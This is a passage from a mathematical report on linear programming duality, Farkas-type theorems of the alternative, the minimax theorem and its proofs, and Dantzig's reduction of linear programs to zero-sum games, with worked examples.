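### When the dual has no feasible point

Now suppose that the primal is feasible but the dual is not. The dual's constraints, −yA ≤ −c with y ≥ 0, are a system of inequalities like any other, so Farkas' lemma supplies a certificate against them. It consists of one multiplier for each dual constraint, that is, a vector d with

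d ≥ 0, Ad ≤ 0 and c·d > 0.

Since d has one entry for each primal unknown, we can also read it as a direction in which to move x. If x is feasible, then so is x + αd for every α ≥ 0, because d ≥ 0 keeps the unknowns nonnegative and Ad ≤ 0 keeps the other constraints satisfied. The objective rises by αc·d, which grows without bound as α increases because c·d > 0. A vector d with these three properties is an *improving ray*. The simplex method's test for unboundedness looks for such a ray, and Frankovich and Gupta (2009) conclude in *15.093*, notes for an MIT course on optimisation, that the dual is infeasible whenever the test finds one.

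So if the primal is feasible, either the dual is also feasible and the two optima are equal, or the dual is infeasible and the primal is unbounded. A feasible linear program with a bounded objective therefore always reaches its best value. This may not be true of other kinds of optimisation. For example, 1/x gets arbitrarily close to 0 for x ≥ 1 but never reaches it.

The same reasoning works with the roles exchanged. If the primal is infeasible, it has a Farkas certificate r, with r ≥ 0, rA ≥ 0 and b·r < 0. Adding multiples of r to a feasible y keeps it feasible and lowers b·y forever, so a feasible dual must be unbounded. Each program could in principle have an optimum, be unbounded or be infeasible, which makes nine combinations. Only four can occur:

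| Primal | Dual | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Has an optimum | Has the same optimum | Feasible x and y with c·x = b·y |
| Unbounded | Infeasible | A feasible x and an improving ray d |
| Infeasible | Unbounded | A feasible y and a Farkas certificate r |
| Infeasible | Infeasible | An improving ray d and a Farkas certificate r |

Dvorak and Kolmogorov state most of the table as one theorem by allowing infinite optima. In this report's form of the programs, an infeasible maximisation has the value −∞ and an unbounded one +∞, and the signs are reversed for a minimisation. The two optima then agree whenever at least one program is feasible. If neither is, the primal has the value −∞ and the dual +∞.

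### Why a feasible primal does not refute the dual

A linear program and its dual are ordinarily both feasible, as in the first row of the table, so the feasibility of the primal does not imply that the dual is infeasible. In this respect they differ from the two systems in a theorem of the alternative, where a solution to one shows that the other has none.

A feasible x does not prove that the dual is infeasible, because primal feasibility depends on A and b, while dual feasibility depends on A and c. *IEOR 240 LP Theory Notes* (Adler, 2021) proves that for any A, b and c, either a feasible y or an improving ray exists, but not both. This holds even if the primal is infeasible. So to prove the dual infeasible, we have to produce an improving ray.

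A single constraint is enough to see the difference. Let x₁ and x₂ be nonnegative, with

x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.

The point (0, 0) is feasible whatever the objective is. If we maximise x₁ − x₂, the dual is to minimise y subject to y ≥ 0, y ≥ 1 and −y ≥ −1. Its only feasible value is y = 1, and both programs have the optimum 1.

If we maximise x₁ + x₂ instead, the dual constraints become y ≥ 1 and −y ≥ 1, which no y satisfies. To prove this, we multiply each constraint by the corresponding entry of the direction d = (1, 1) and add the results, which gives 0 ≥ 2. In the primal, moving from x to x + d leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged and raises the objective by 2.

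Both versions have the same feasible region, which is unbounded in the direction d = (1, 1). For the objective x₁ − x₂, however, c·d = 0, so the objective stays constant along that direction. An unbounded region therefore doesn't prove that the dual is infeasible either, because the objective must also increase along a ray in the region.

An improving ray also does its work when there is no feasible point from which to follow it. Take

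- x₁ − x₂ ≤ −1
- −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1

with x₁ and x₂ nonnegative, and maximise x₁ + x₂. Adding the two constraints gives 0 ≤ −2, so the primal is infeasible. The dual constraints are y₁ − y₂ ≥ 1 and −y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1, which add up to 0 ≥ 2, so the dual is infeasible as well. The ray (1, 1) is still a valid certificate against the dual: Ad = (0, 0) and c·d = 2. It doesn't make the primal unbounded, since a program without feasible points has no large values to offer. Adler accordingly requires two pieces of evidence for unboundedness, a feasible point and a ray.

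Adler's own example of a pair in which both programs are infeasible is even smaller. In maximisation form, the primal is to maximise x subject to 0·x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 0, and the dual constraint is 0·y ≥ 1. The direction d = 1 is an improving ray, and r = 1 certifies that the primal is infeasible.

This example also shows that the table's step from an unbounded primal to an infeasible dual cannot be reversed. The step holds because a feasible y would bound the primal objective, but an infeasible dual implies an unbounded primal only if the primal is feasible.

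### Homogeneous programs

In one family of programs the tempting inference is nearly right, and the computation of equilibria depends on it. Let U be a matrix and consider the program

maximise x₁ + … + xₙ subject to Ux ≥ 0, x ≥ 0.

It is *homogeneous*: the constants on the right are all zero, so any positive multiple of a feasible point is feasible. In the notation used so far, A = −U, b = 0, and every entry of c is 1. The dual therefore has nothing to minimise and simply asks for a y with

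yU ≤ −1, y ≥ 0,

where the inequality holds in every component.

The point x = 0 is always feasible, so its feasibility doesn't show whether the dual is feasible. Any nonzero feasible x is an improving ray, because the direction d = x has no negative entries, Ad = −Ux ≤ 0, and c·d is the sum of the entries of x, which is positive. Such an x therefore certifies that the dual is infeasible. Conversely, if the dual is infeasible, it has an improving ray, and that ray is a nonzero feasible x. For these programs, then, finding a nonzero feasible point is the same task as proving the dual infeasible.

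We can check this on two matrices. If U has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the constraints force x₁ = x₂, and x = (1, 1) is feasible. The dual requires y₁ − y₂ ≤ −1 and −y₁ + y₂ ≤ −1. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2, so the dual has no solution. If U has rows (1, −2) and (−2, 1), the constraints require x₁ ≥ 2x₂ and x₂ ≥ 2x₁, which only x = 0 satisfies. The dual then has the solution y = (1, 1), since both entries of yU are −1.

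This is Ville's theorem for A = −U, except that scaling y up turns yA > 0 into yA ≥ 1.

*Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010) uses dual constraints of this form. In that paper, x has one entry for each combination of the players' actions, and any nonzero solution x becomes a correlated equilibrium when we divide it by the sum of its entries.

Farina and Pipis (2024), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, take a step that a hurried reader could mistake for the false shortcut. They label two problems (P) and (D), observe that (P) is feasible, and conclude that (D) is infeasible. For a matrix game with payoff matrix A, their problems are:

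- (P): find a mixed strategy p with pA ≥ 0
- (D): find a vector z ≥ 0 with Az ≤ −1

If (P) has a solution, (D) has none, because solutions to both would make pAz at least 0 and at most −1. A lemma in the paper proves that (P) and (D) are alternatives, meaning that exactly one of them has a solution, even when the players choose from more general compact convex sets. The probabilities in p add up to 1, so (P) rules out the zero vector. Without that condition, the zero vector would always solve (P), and the feasibility of (P) would imply nothing about (D).

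### Bounded feasible regions and Clark's theorem

The primal constraints alone sometimes determine whether the dual is feasible. If the primal's feasible region is nonempty and bounded, the dual is feasible for every objective c, which is the opposite of the shortcut's answer.

Ville's theorem gives a quick proof. Suppose that some nonzero d ≥ 0 had Ad ≤ 0. Then x + αd would be feasible for every feasible x and every α ≥ 0, so the feasible region would be unbounded. So no such d exists, and by Ville's theorem there is a w ≥ 0 with wA > 0. Every entry of wA is positive, so a large enough multiple y = αw satisfies yA ≥ c and is feasible for the dual.

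Roughgarden's constraints define a bounded region, and w = (1, 0) works, since wA = (4, 1). If we change the objective to 1000x₁ + 1000x₂, the new dual has the feasible solution y = (1000, 0). This solution gives a poor bound, but strong duality only requires the dual to be feasible.

The vector w also proves that the region is bounded. Scale it so that every entry of wA is at least 1. Then every feasible x satisfies

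x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ wAx ≤ b·w,

and since no entry is negative, none can exceed b·w. So if a feasible region is unbounded, no such w exists, and by Ville's theorem there is a nonzero d ≥ 0 with Ad ≤ 0. The dual is then infeasible for the objective x₁ + … + xₙ, which increases along d, and feasible for the objective 0, where y = 0 will do. Knowing the feasible region is enough to decide the matter only when the region is bounded.

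Once we have w, we can add any positive multiple of it to a feasible y without violating yA ≥ c. The dual's feasible region is therefore unbounded whenever the primal's is bounded and nonempty. F. E. Clark's version of this result, published in the *American Mathematical Monthly* in 1961, is that if a linear program has a solution, then its feasible region or its dual's is unbounded. Frankovich and Gupta need only one of the two programs to be feasible. Some such condition is necessary because if both programs are infeasible, both regions are empty and therefore bounded.

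In *Extensions of a Theorem by Clark* (December 1961), Charnes, Cooper and Thompson published the sharper statement that a nonempty bounded region on one side implies a nonempty unbounded region on the other. To find w without Ville's theorem, they replaced the objective with x₁ + … + xₙ, which has an optimum because the region is bounded. Strong duality then gives a w with wA ≥ 1.

They also noticed that Clark's theorem depends on how one writes the program. If we maximise a single free unknown x subject to x = 1, the dual is to minimise y subject to y = 1. Both regions consist of one point, so both are bounded. Clark had tacitly assumed inequalities and nonnegative unknowns. We can put the example in that form by writing x = x₁ − x₂ and replacing the equation with two inequalities. Both regions become unbounded, since x₁ and x₂ can grow together. Adding the redundant condition x ≥ 0 to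 the original program doesn't change its feasible region, but it relaxes the dual constraint from y = 1 to y ≥ 1, which makes the dual region unbounded.

### Short proofs of both answers

Deciding whether a system Ax = b with rational coefficients has a solution x ≥ 0 is a yes-or-no problem. A solution proves "yes", and a Farkas certificate proves "no", which suggests that the problem is in both *NP* and *co-NP*. A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. It is in *co-NP* if every "no" has such a proof.

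A proof that a computer can check quickly must be short, so we need a solution whose numbers don't have too many digits. Carathéodory's theorem, which von Stengel uses for a similar purpose, guarantees one. If Ax = b has a nonnegative solution, it has one that uses only linearly independent columns of A. To see why, suppose that the columns with positive weights in a solution x are dependent. Then some combination of them, with weights z that are not all zero, adds up to zero. Moving x along z or −z leaves Ax unchanged, and we can continue until one of the positive weights reaches 0. Repeating this removes columns until the rest are independent.

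The remaining weights are the unique solution of a set of linear equations, so by Cramer's rule each is a ratio of two determinants. If the data are whole numbers of at most L digits, a determinant with k rows is a sum of k! products, each smaller than 10ᴸᵏ in absolute value. With ten rows and three-digit entries, the determinant has at most 37 digits. In general, its length grows roughly like k(L + log k), which is polynomial in k and L.

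Certificates are short for the same reason. We can scale a certificate y so that b·y = −1. The conditions yA ≥ 0 and b·y = −1 then form a linear system, which we can rewrite in equation form. If this system has a solution, it has a short one. Checking either kind of proof takes some multiplications and additions, so the question is in both NP and co-NP.

The same holds for optimisation. To prove that a linear program has a feasible point with value at least v, one gives the point. To prove that it has no such point, one gives either a dual feasible y with b·y < v or a Farkas certificate that the program is infeasible. An improving ray takes no more space to write down than these, so every row of the table above has a short proof.

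A short proof can exist without our knowing how to find it. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method can find solutions in polynomial time. But Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this is only *weakly* polynomial, because longer numbers slow each operation and also increase the number of operations. Finding a *strongly* polynomial algorithm, whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of constraints and unknowns, remained an open problem until November 24, 2026. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released one that day.

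## Proving the value of a zero-sum game

In the running example, with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 1), equalising the payoffs gave a pair of strategies that proves the value. Farkas' lemma implies that every matrix game has such a pair, because whenever the column player cannot keep the payoff at or below a given level, the multipliers that prove this are a strategy for the row player.

### Multipliers as a mixed strategy

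Pick a threshold t and ask whether some mixed strategy q keeps the expected payment at or below t against every row. In the running game with t = 0, q ≥ 0 must satisfy

- 3q₁ − q₂ ≤ 0
- −2q₁ + q₂ ≤ 0
- q₁ + q₂ = 1

Three times the first line plus four times the second gives q₁ + q₂ ≤ 0, which contradicts the third. So no column strategy keeps the payoff at or below 0. Dividing the multipliers (3, 4) by their sum gives (3/7, 4/7), the row player's optimal strategy. The same division turns the column totals (1, 1) into (1/7, 1/7), so this strategy earns 1/7 against each column.

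This works for any game and any threshold. If no q satisfies Aq ≤ t, q ≥ 0 and q₁ + … + qₙ = 1, Farkas' lemma gives nonnegative multipliers p for the rows and a number s, of either sign, for the equation. Every entry of pA + s is at least 0, while t(p₁ + … + pₘ) + s is negative. So every entry of pA is at least −s, which is greater than t(p₁ + … + pₘ). The vector p can't be zero, since −s would then have to be both positive and at most 0. We can therefore scale p so that its entries sum to 1, and every entry of pA then exceeds t. So for each t, exactly one of these exists:

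- a column strategy q with Aq ≤ t in every component
- a row strategy p with pA > t in every component

Both cannot exist, because pAq would be at most t and also greater than t.

A certificate against one threshold need not be an optimal strategy. The multipliers (9, 11) also refute t = 0, with column totals of 5 and 2, but when scaled to probabilities they guarantee only 1/10. Any probability for row 1 strictly between 2/5 and 1/2 refutes t = 0. As t rises towards 1/7, this range shrinks to 3/7, and at t = 1/7 no multipliers work, because q = (2/7, 5/7) solves the system.

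### The minimax theorem from Ville's theorem

For t = 0 the alternative is Ville's theorem, with both vectors scaled to sum to 1. We can reduce any other threshold t to this case by subtracting t from every entry of A. This lowers the expected payment pAq by t for every p and q, because probabilities sum to 1. Von Stengel uses this shift to derive the minimax theorem.

Let u be the highest payoff that the row player can guarantee, and let p be a strategy that guarantees it. This maximum exists because the guaranteed payoff varies continuously with the strategy over a closed and bounded set. Subtracting u from every entry of the payoff matrix gives a matrix A′. The most the row player can now guarantee is 0, so no strategy r satisfies rA′ > 0. By Ville's theorem, some nonzero x ≥ 0 satisfies A′x ≤ 0. Dividing x by its sum gives a column strategy q that limits the row player's payoff to at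 most 0 in the shifted game, and therefore to at most u in the original game. Since p guarantees at least u, u is the value.

In the running example, subtracting 1/7 from each payoff and multiplying by 7 to clear the fractions gives the rows (20, −8) and (−15, 6). Both rows have a zero dot product with x = (2, 5), and scaling x so that its entries sum to 1 gives q = (2/7, 5/7).

Conversely, the existence of the value implies Ville's theorem. If no nonzero x ≥ 0 satisfies Ax ≤ 0, then no column strategy keeps the expected payoff at or below 0, so the value v is positive. An optimal row strategy p therefore satisfies pA ≥ v > 0 in every component.

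### An interval for the value

Any strategies p and q, optimal or not, bound the value of the game between L, the smallest entry of pA, and U, the largest entry of Aq. The strategy p proves that the system has no solution for any threshold t below L, and q solves the system for every t from U upwards. Only the thresholds with L ≤ t < U remain undecided.

Rounding the optimal strategies of the running game to two decimals gives p = (0.43, 0.57) and q = (0.29, 0.71). With p, the row player earns 0.15 and 0.14 against the two columns. With q, the column player concedes 0.16 and 0.13 against the two rows. So the value is between 0.14 and 0.16, and anyone can confirm this without knowing that the exact value is 1/7.

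The gap U − L also bounds how far each strategy is from optimal. Here p guarantees at most 0.02 less than the value, and q concedes at most 0.02 more. But a wide gap doesn't show which strategy is far from optimal. If the row player uses the optimal (3/7, 4/7) and the column player always picks column 1, the interval runs from 1/7 to 3, and the whole gap is due to the column player's strategy.

### Loomis's induction and direct elimination

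The minimax theorem also has proofs that use no theorem of the alternative. Lynn Loomis published one in 1946, by induction on the number of rows plus the number of columns. A game with one row and one column has a value. In a larger game, let u be the row player's best guarantee, reached by p, and let v be the lowest cap the column player can enforce, reached by q. Then u ≤ pAq ≤ v, and we have to show that u = v.

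If every entry of pA equals u and every entry of Aq equals v, then pAq equals both, so u = v. Otherwise some row or column has slack. Suppose row k gives an expected payoff less than v against q; for a column, the same argument works with the players exchanged. We delete row k. By the induction hypothesis, the smaller game has a value w, and w ≤ u because the row player can still guarantee w in the full game.

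Suppose w were less than v. The column player could then mix q with a small weight of an optimal strategy from the smaller game. Each remaining row would yield less than v against this mixture. Row k yields less than v against q, so it would also yield less than v against the mixture if the weight were small enough. The column player would then have a cap lower than v, which is impossible. So v ≤ w ≤ u ≤ v, and all three are equal.

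The matrix with rows (2, 3) and (1, 0), on which the equalising method failed, illustrates the step. The column player's best strategy is column 1, against which row 2 earns 1 instead of 2. Deleting row 2 leaves the single row (2, 3), whose value, 2, is also the value of the whole game.

Von Stengel thinks this should be the standard textbook proof, though few people know it. Loomis stated a slightly more general theorem with a second matrix B whose entries are all positive: there are strategies p and q and a number v such that Aq ≤ vBq and pA ≥ vpB. When every entry of B is 1, this is the minimax theorem. Von Stengel tried to extend the induction to a direct proof of linear programming duality, but found this difficult.

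Both proofs so far assume that the players' best guarantees exist, which takes an argument about continuity. Voorneveld avoids this by treating the cap v as one more unknown and applying Fourier–Motzkin elimination. To keep the example short, substitute q₂ = 1 − q₁ in the running game. The column player then needs

- 4q₁ − 1 ≤ v
- 1 − 3q₁ ≤ v
- 0 ≤ q₁ ≤ 1

The upper bounds on q₁ are (1 + v)/4 and 1, and the lower bounds are (1 − v)/3 and 0. Requiring each lower bound to be at most each upper bound gives v ≥ 1/7, v ≥ −2, v ≥ −1 and 0 ≤ 1. The strongest condition is v ≥ 1/7, so the lowest cap the column player can enforce is 1/7.

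The same calculation gives the row player's strategy. The bound v ≥ 1/7 came from dividing the first line by 4 and the second by 3, so the multipliers are 1/4 and 1/3, which become 3/7 and 4/7 when scaled to sum to 1. In general, elimination ends with a strongest lower bound v ≥ v*. The multipliers p on the payoff rows that produce this bound sum to 1 because v has coefficient −1 in each of those rows. The coefficients of q must also cancel, and the only other constraints that contribute to them are q ≥ 0 and the equation, so every entry of pA must be at least v*.

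This proof, like the elimination proof of Farkas' lemma, works over any ordered field, so a matrix game with rational payoffs has a rational value and rational optimal strategies.

### Actions that are never a best reply

Ville's theorem also applies to games that are not zero-sum. Let A be the matrix of one player's payoffs, with a row for each of that player's actions and a column for each of the opponent's. Row k is a *best reply* to a belief q if no other row has a higher expected payoff against q. A mixture p of rows *strictly dominates* row k if its expected payoff is higher than row k's in every column.

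A row dominated by a mixture of other rows is never a best reply, because under every belief the mixture earns more, and so does at least one row in it. It is less obvious that a row that is never a best reply must be dominated by a single mixture, since different rows might earn more than it under different beliefs.

Let D be the matrix obtained by subtracting row k from every row of A. Row k is a best reply to a mixed strategy q exactly when Dq ≤ 0, and a mixed strategy p strictly dominates row k exactly when pD > 0. By Ville's theorem, either such a q or such a p exists, but not both.

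In a game with rows (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), neither of the first two rows dominates the third, since each gives 0 in one of the columns. The third row is a best reply to q only if 3q₁ ≤ 1 and 3q₂ ≤ 1. Adding these inequalities, each multiplied by 1, gives 3 ≤ 2, so the third row is never a best reply. Dividing these multipliers by their sum gives a mixture of half of each of the first two rows, which dominates the third because it gives 3/2 in both columns instead of 1. If we change the third row to (2, 2), it becomes the best reply to q = (1/2, 1/2), and no mixture dominates it.

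David Pearce published this equivalence in 1984. According to *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024), Pearce's proof uses the minimax theorem. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) describes his proof as based on Nash's theorem, of which the minimax theorem is a special case, and gives a separating-hyperplane proof instead. Ball lists the equivalence among the results in economics that follow more directly from a theorem of the alternative.

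Carathéodory's theorem implies that a dominating mixture never needs more actions than the opponent has, because after scaling, the condition pD > 0 becomes one equation for each column, pD − s = 1 with s ≥ 0. *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* proves a tight bound on the number of actions needed.

*Weak dominance* requires a mixture to earn at least as much as row k in every column and more in at least one. By the second half of the theorem in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, a mixture weakly dominates an action exactly when the action is not a best reply to any belief that gives every column positive probability. This also follows from the recipe for mixed systems, because adding the strict inequalities q > 0 to Dq ≤ 0 changes the alternative to pD ≥ 0 with pD ≠ 0. With rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), for example, the second row is a best reply if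 column 1 is certain, but not if column 2 has positive probability.

*The Many Faces of Rationalizability* states Pearce's result for two players. With three or more, the same proof works if each column stands for a combination of the opponents' actions. A belief q is then a distribution over these combinations, which allows the opponents' choices to be correlated. If beliefs must treat those choices as independent, an action that no mixture dominates may not be a best reply to any belief.

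### Convex strategy sets

The alternative that Farina and Pipis use for matrix games also holds when the strategies are not probability vectors. Let p and q come from nonempty convex sets P and Q that are *compact*, which in finite dimensions means closed and bounded. Exactly one of these exists:

- a strategy p in P with pAq ≥ 0 for every q in Q
- a vector z = kq, with q in Q and k ≥ 0, such that pAz ≤ −1 for every p in P

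As in a matrix game, p and z cannot both exist, because pAz would be at least 0 and at most −1. Suppose that no such z exists. Then for every q the row player has some reply worth at least 0. Otherwise, some q would hold every payoff below 0, the highest payoff would be some negative number −γ, and z = q/γ would make every payoff at most −1. By the minimax theorem, some single p therefore guarantees at least 0. If P and Q are polytopes, von Neumann's theorem is enough, because we can treat their finitely many corners as pure strategies. Sets with curved boundaries need a more general minimax theorem, such as the one below.

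The scaling replaces the strict condition "every payoff is negative" with the weak inequality pAz ≤ −1. Subtract 1/2 from every entry of the running game, which gives the rows (5/2, −3/2) and (−5/2, 1/2) and the value 1/7 − 1/2 = −5/14. The strategy q = (2/7, 5/7) earns the row player −5/14 whichever row they choose. Multiplying q by 14/5 gives z = (4/5, 2), and the two payoffs become

- (5/2)(4/5) − (3/2)·2 = 2 − 3 = −1
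- −(5/2)(4/5) + (1/2)·2 = −2 + 1 = −1

The entries of z add up to 14/5, so z is not a mixed strategy. No z with a smaller sum would work, because the column player cannot do better than −5/14 per unit of probability. The closer the value is to 0, the larger this sum has to be.

Subtracting a constant from every entry of A changes all payoffs by the same amount only if the strategies' entries sum to 1. For other sets, Farina and Pipis add an extra coordinate, always equal to 1, to every p and q, and add a row and column to A that are zero except for −t in the corner. This changes the payoff from pAq to pAq − t. When the column player's vector is scaled by k to give z, the extra coordinate of z equals k.

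Compactness matters even in one dimension. Let P be the numbers strictly between −1 and 0, let Q contain only the number 1, and let the payoff be pq. Every p gives a negative payoff, so no p guarantees 0. But for any fixed k, we can choose p to bring pk as close to 0 as we like, so no z keeps every payoff at or below −1 either.

### Sion's theorem and the game of the larger integer

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved a minimax theorem for payoffs f(p, q) that need not be linear. The row player's best guarantee equals the column player's lowest cap under these conditions:

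- The strategy sets P and Q are convex, and at least one of them is compact.
- For each q and each number c, the strategies p with f(p, q) ≥ c form a convex set, and for each p, so do the strategies q with f(p, q) ≤ c.
- The payoff never drops suddenly when p reaches a limit (*upper semicontinuity*) and never jumps up suddenly when q does (*lower semicontinuity*).

Earlier proofs either separated convex sets with a hyperplane or used a fixed-point theorem. Sion's conditions are too weak for either method, so he used a combinatorial theorem about coverings of a simplex.

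In one zero-sum game, two players each name a positive integer. Whoever names the larger one wins 1 from the other, and neither wins anything if they tie. *Existence of equilibria in countable games* (2012) recounts that Abraham Wald introduced this game in 1945 to show that the minimax theorem can fail when the strategy sets are infinite.

The probabilities in any mixed strategy of the row player sum to 1, so there is some N that the row player exceeds less than 1% of the time. A column player who names N + 1 then wins more than 99% of the time. The same argument works for any smaller percentage, so no row strategy guarantees more than −1. By symmetry, no column strategy caps the row player's expected payoff below 1. This gap is as wide as the payoffs allow, and for any threshold strictly between −1 and 1, neither half of the alternative holds.

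The game fails only the compactness condition of Sion's theorem. The mixed strategies form a convex set, and the expected payoff is linear in each player's strategy and changes little when the probabilities change little. But neither player's set is compact, because the strategies "name 1", "name 2", "name 3" and so on put their probability on ever larger integers and never approach any mixed strategy. If we restrict the row player to the integers up to N, that player's set becomes compact and the game has value −1, since the column player can always name N + 1.

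Compactness reduces an infinite game to a finite one. Suppose that for every q the row player has a reply worth more than c. By semicontinuity, each reply is also worth more than c against all strategies close to q, and if Q is compact, finitely many replies are enough to cover all of Q. If the same is true for the column player, a gap in the infinite game would also appear in a finite one, which von Neumann's theorem rules out. In Wald's game, for any given q, some integer beats q almost all the time, but no finite list of integers is enough, because the column player can name a number larger than all of them.

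Semicontinuity is needed too. In Sion's example, each player picks a number from 0 to 1, without mixing. The row player receives 0 if the row number is below 1/2 and the column number is 0, or if the row number is at least 1/2 and the column number is 1. Otherwise the row player receives 1. A column player who knows the row number can always hold the payoff to 0, while a row player who knows the column number can always earn 1.

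Even with mixed strategies, a game with such jumps may have no value. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, discuss a game that Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957, in which the players pick x and y from 0 to 1. The row player receives −1 if x < y < x + 1/2, 0 if y equals x or x + 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The row player can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/3 by playing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. The column player can hold the row player to at most 3/7 by playing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Sion and Wolfe proved that no pair of mixed strategies completely closes the gap between 1/3 and 3/7.

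One response is to allow more strategies. A *finitely additive* probability obeys the usual rules for finitely many events, but the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events need not sum to the probability that one of them occurs. A player can then choose an integer at random so that, for any given integer, the choice is larger with probability 1. Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in such strategies.

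Wald's game still doesn't get a single value this way. If both players use such a strategy, each beats any fixed choice of the other with certainty, so the expected payoff depends on whose choice we average over first. *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies* (Capraro, 2011) restores the symmetry by restricting the players' strategies, and obtains the value 0. In Khan and colleagues' analysis, every payoff from −1 to 1 is an equilibrium payoff of the game, but only −1, 0 and 1 are limits of finite versions. Which limit we get depends on whether one player can name larger numbers than the other. In the Sion–Wolfe game, the row player's limiting payoff is 2/5 if the finite versions offer both players the same numbers, and 1/3 if the column player can get closer to 1/2 from below. They conclude that a zero-sum game on a continuum need not have a single value until we specify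 which finite games it stands for.

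## Rewriting a linear program as a zero-sum game

Solving a matrix game is a linear programming problem. The row player looks for a strategy p and the largest u with pA ≥ u in every component, and the column player looks for a strategy q and the smallest v with Aq ≤ v in every component. These two programs are dual to each other and both are feasible, so strong duality proves the minimax theorem. To rewrite a linear program as a game, we need a game whose optimal strategies solve the program. Dantzig published one in 1951 and credited the idea for its matrix to Albert Tucker.

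### Dantzig's symmetric game

Start with the usual program, which maximises c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, with m constraints and n unknowns. In Dantzig's game both players choose from the same m + n + 1 pure strategies: one for each constraint, one for each unknown, and one extra. A mixed strategy therefore has the form z = (y, x, t), where y contains the probabilities of the constraints, x those of the unknowns, and t is the probability of the extra strategy. The row player's payoffs form a matrix B, shown here in blocks (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged):

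| | y | x | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 0 | A | −b |
| **x** | −Aᵀ | 0 | c |
| **t** | b | −c | 0 |

If the players swap their choices, the payment changes sign, so any strategy earns 0 on average against itself. Neither player can guarantee a profit, because the opponent could copy the strategy, and the value of the game is 0. By the minimax theorem, the column player has a strategy z with Bz ≤ 0. Written out block by block, this means

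- Ax ≤ tb
- yA ≥ tc
- b·y ≤ c·x

Apart from the factor t, these are the conditions for x and y to be feasible with matching objective values. Therefore, if t is positive, x/t and y/t are optimal for the primal and the dual. In the game for Roughgarden's pair of programs, each player has five pure strategies, and z = (1, 3, 3, 2, 7)/16 is optimal. Dividing by t = 7/16 gives y = (1/7, 3/7) and x = (3/7, 2/7), as before.

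Now suppose the last inequality is strict, so b·y < c·x. Then t must be 0, since otherwise x/t and y/t would violate weak duality. This leaves Ax ≤ 0, yA ≥ 0 and b·y < c·x, so at least one of b·y < 0 and c·x > 0 holds. If b·y < 0, then y is a Farkas certificate that the primal is infeasible. If c·x > 0, then x is an improving ray, which proves that the dual is infeasible. For example, if we maximise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, playing x₁ and x₂ with probability 1/2 each is optimal in the game. Then b·y = 0 and c·x = 1, so (1/2, 1/2) is an improving ray.

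### An optimal strategy that reveals nothing

One case is missing: t can be 0 while b·y equals c·x. Von Stengel gives a tiny example, which is to maximise x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 1, with x₁ and x₂ nonnegative. The unknown x₁ has coefficient 0 everywhere. Dantzig's game is

| | y | x₁ | x₂ | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **x₁** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x₂** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **t** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

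Without x₁ this is rock-paper-scissors. Its only optimal strategy plays y, x₂ and t with probability 1/3 each, which gives the correct solution x₂ = 1 and y = 1. But always choosing x₁ is also optimal, because the game has value 0 and a player who does this never wins or loses. This strategy has t = 0 and b·y = c·x = 0, so we learn nothing about the program from it. If we change the constraint to x₂ ≤ −1, the program becomes infeasible, but always choosing x₁ is still optimal.

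Dantzig pointed out this gap in the 1951 paper and again in a 1963 book. Adler observes in *The equivalence of linear programs and zero-sum games* (2013) that the equivalence nevertheless became folklore.

The gap affects only special programs, but we cannot reliably avoid it by changing the data slightly. In the example, if we maximise εx₁ + x₂ instead of x₂, the program becomes unbounded and its dual infeasible for any ε > 0, however small. Maximising −εx₁ + x₂ would do no harm here, but in general we would have to know which changes are harmless before solving the program.

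Another way out is to assume that some optimal z has either t > 0 or b·y < c·x. Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook on games states essentially this without proof. The assumption is true, but von Stengel shows that it is Tucker's lemma for skew-symmetric matrices such as B, which proves Farkas' lemma directly. When c = 0, either t > 0 and x/t solves Ax ≤ b, or b·y < 0 and y is a Farkas certificate. Since Farkas' lemma proves strong duality without a game, a proof that starts from this assumption does not need the minimax theorem. The usual textbook version, which Adler calls a tautology, fills the gap with a form of Farkas' lemma.

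Tucker's theorem, applied to B, gives an optimal z for which every entry of z − Bz is positive. If both programs are feasible, t is positive, and x/t and y/t are *strictly complementary*: for each constraint, exactly one of the multiplier and the slack is zero, and for each unknown, exactly one of its value and the slack in its dual constraint is zero. Ordinary complementary slackness allows both to be zero. In the example, x = (0, 1) and y = 1 are optimal but not strictly complementary, because x₁ is 0 and its dual constraint, 0·y ≥ 0, has no slack. Replacing x by (1, 1) or (2, 1) makes the pair strictly complementary. The values can differ between strictly complementary pairs, but the same unknowns and multipliers are positive in all of them.

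### Adler's two repairs

Adler works with a system Ax = b, x ≥ 0, which covers linear programs because the primal, the dual and the condition b·y ≤ c·x can be written as one such system. An optimal strategy in the corresponding Dantzig game gives a solution, a Farkas certificate, or a nonzero vector d ≥ 0 with Ad = 0. The vector d doesn't show whether the system has a solution, but it simplifies the problem. Adding a positive multiple of d to x leaves Ax unchanged and raises every unknown for which d has a positive entry, so we can ignore the sign conditions on those unknowns and restore them at the end.

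Suppose the only equation is x₁ − x₂ = 1 and the game returns a multiple of d = (1, 1). We drop both sign conditions and choose any solution of the equation, such as x = (0, −1). Adding d gives the nonnegative solution (1, 0).

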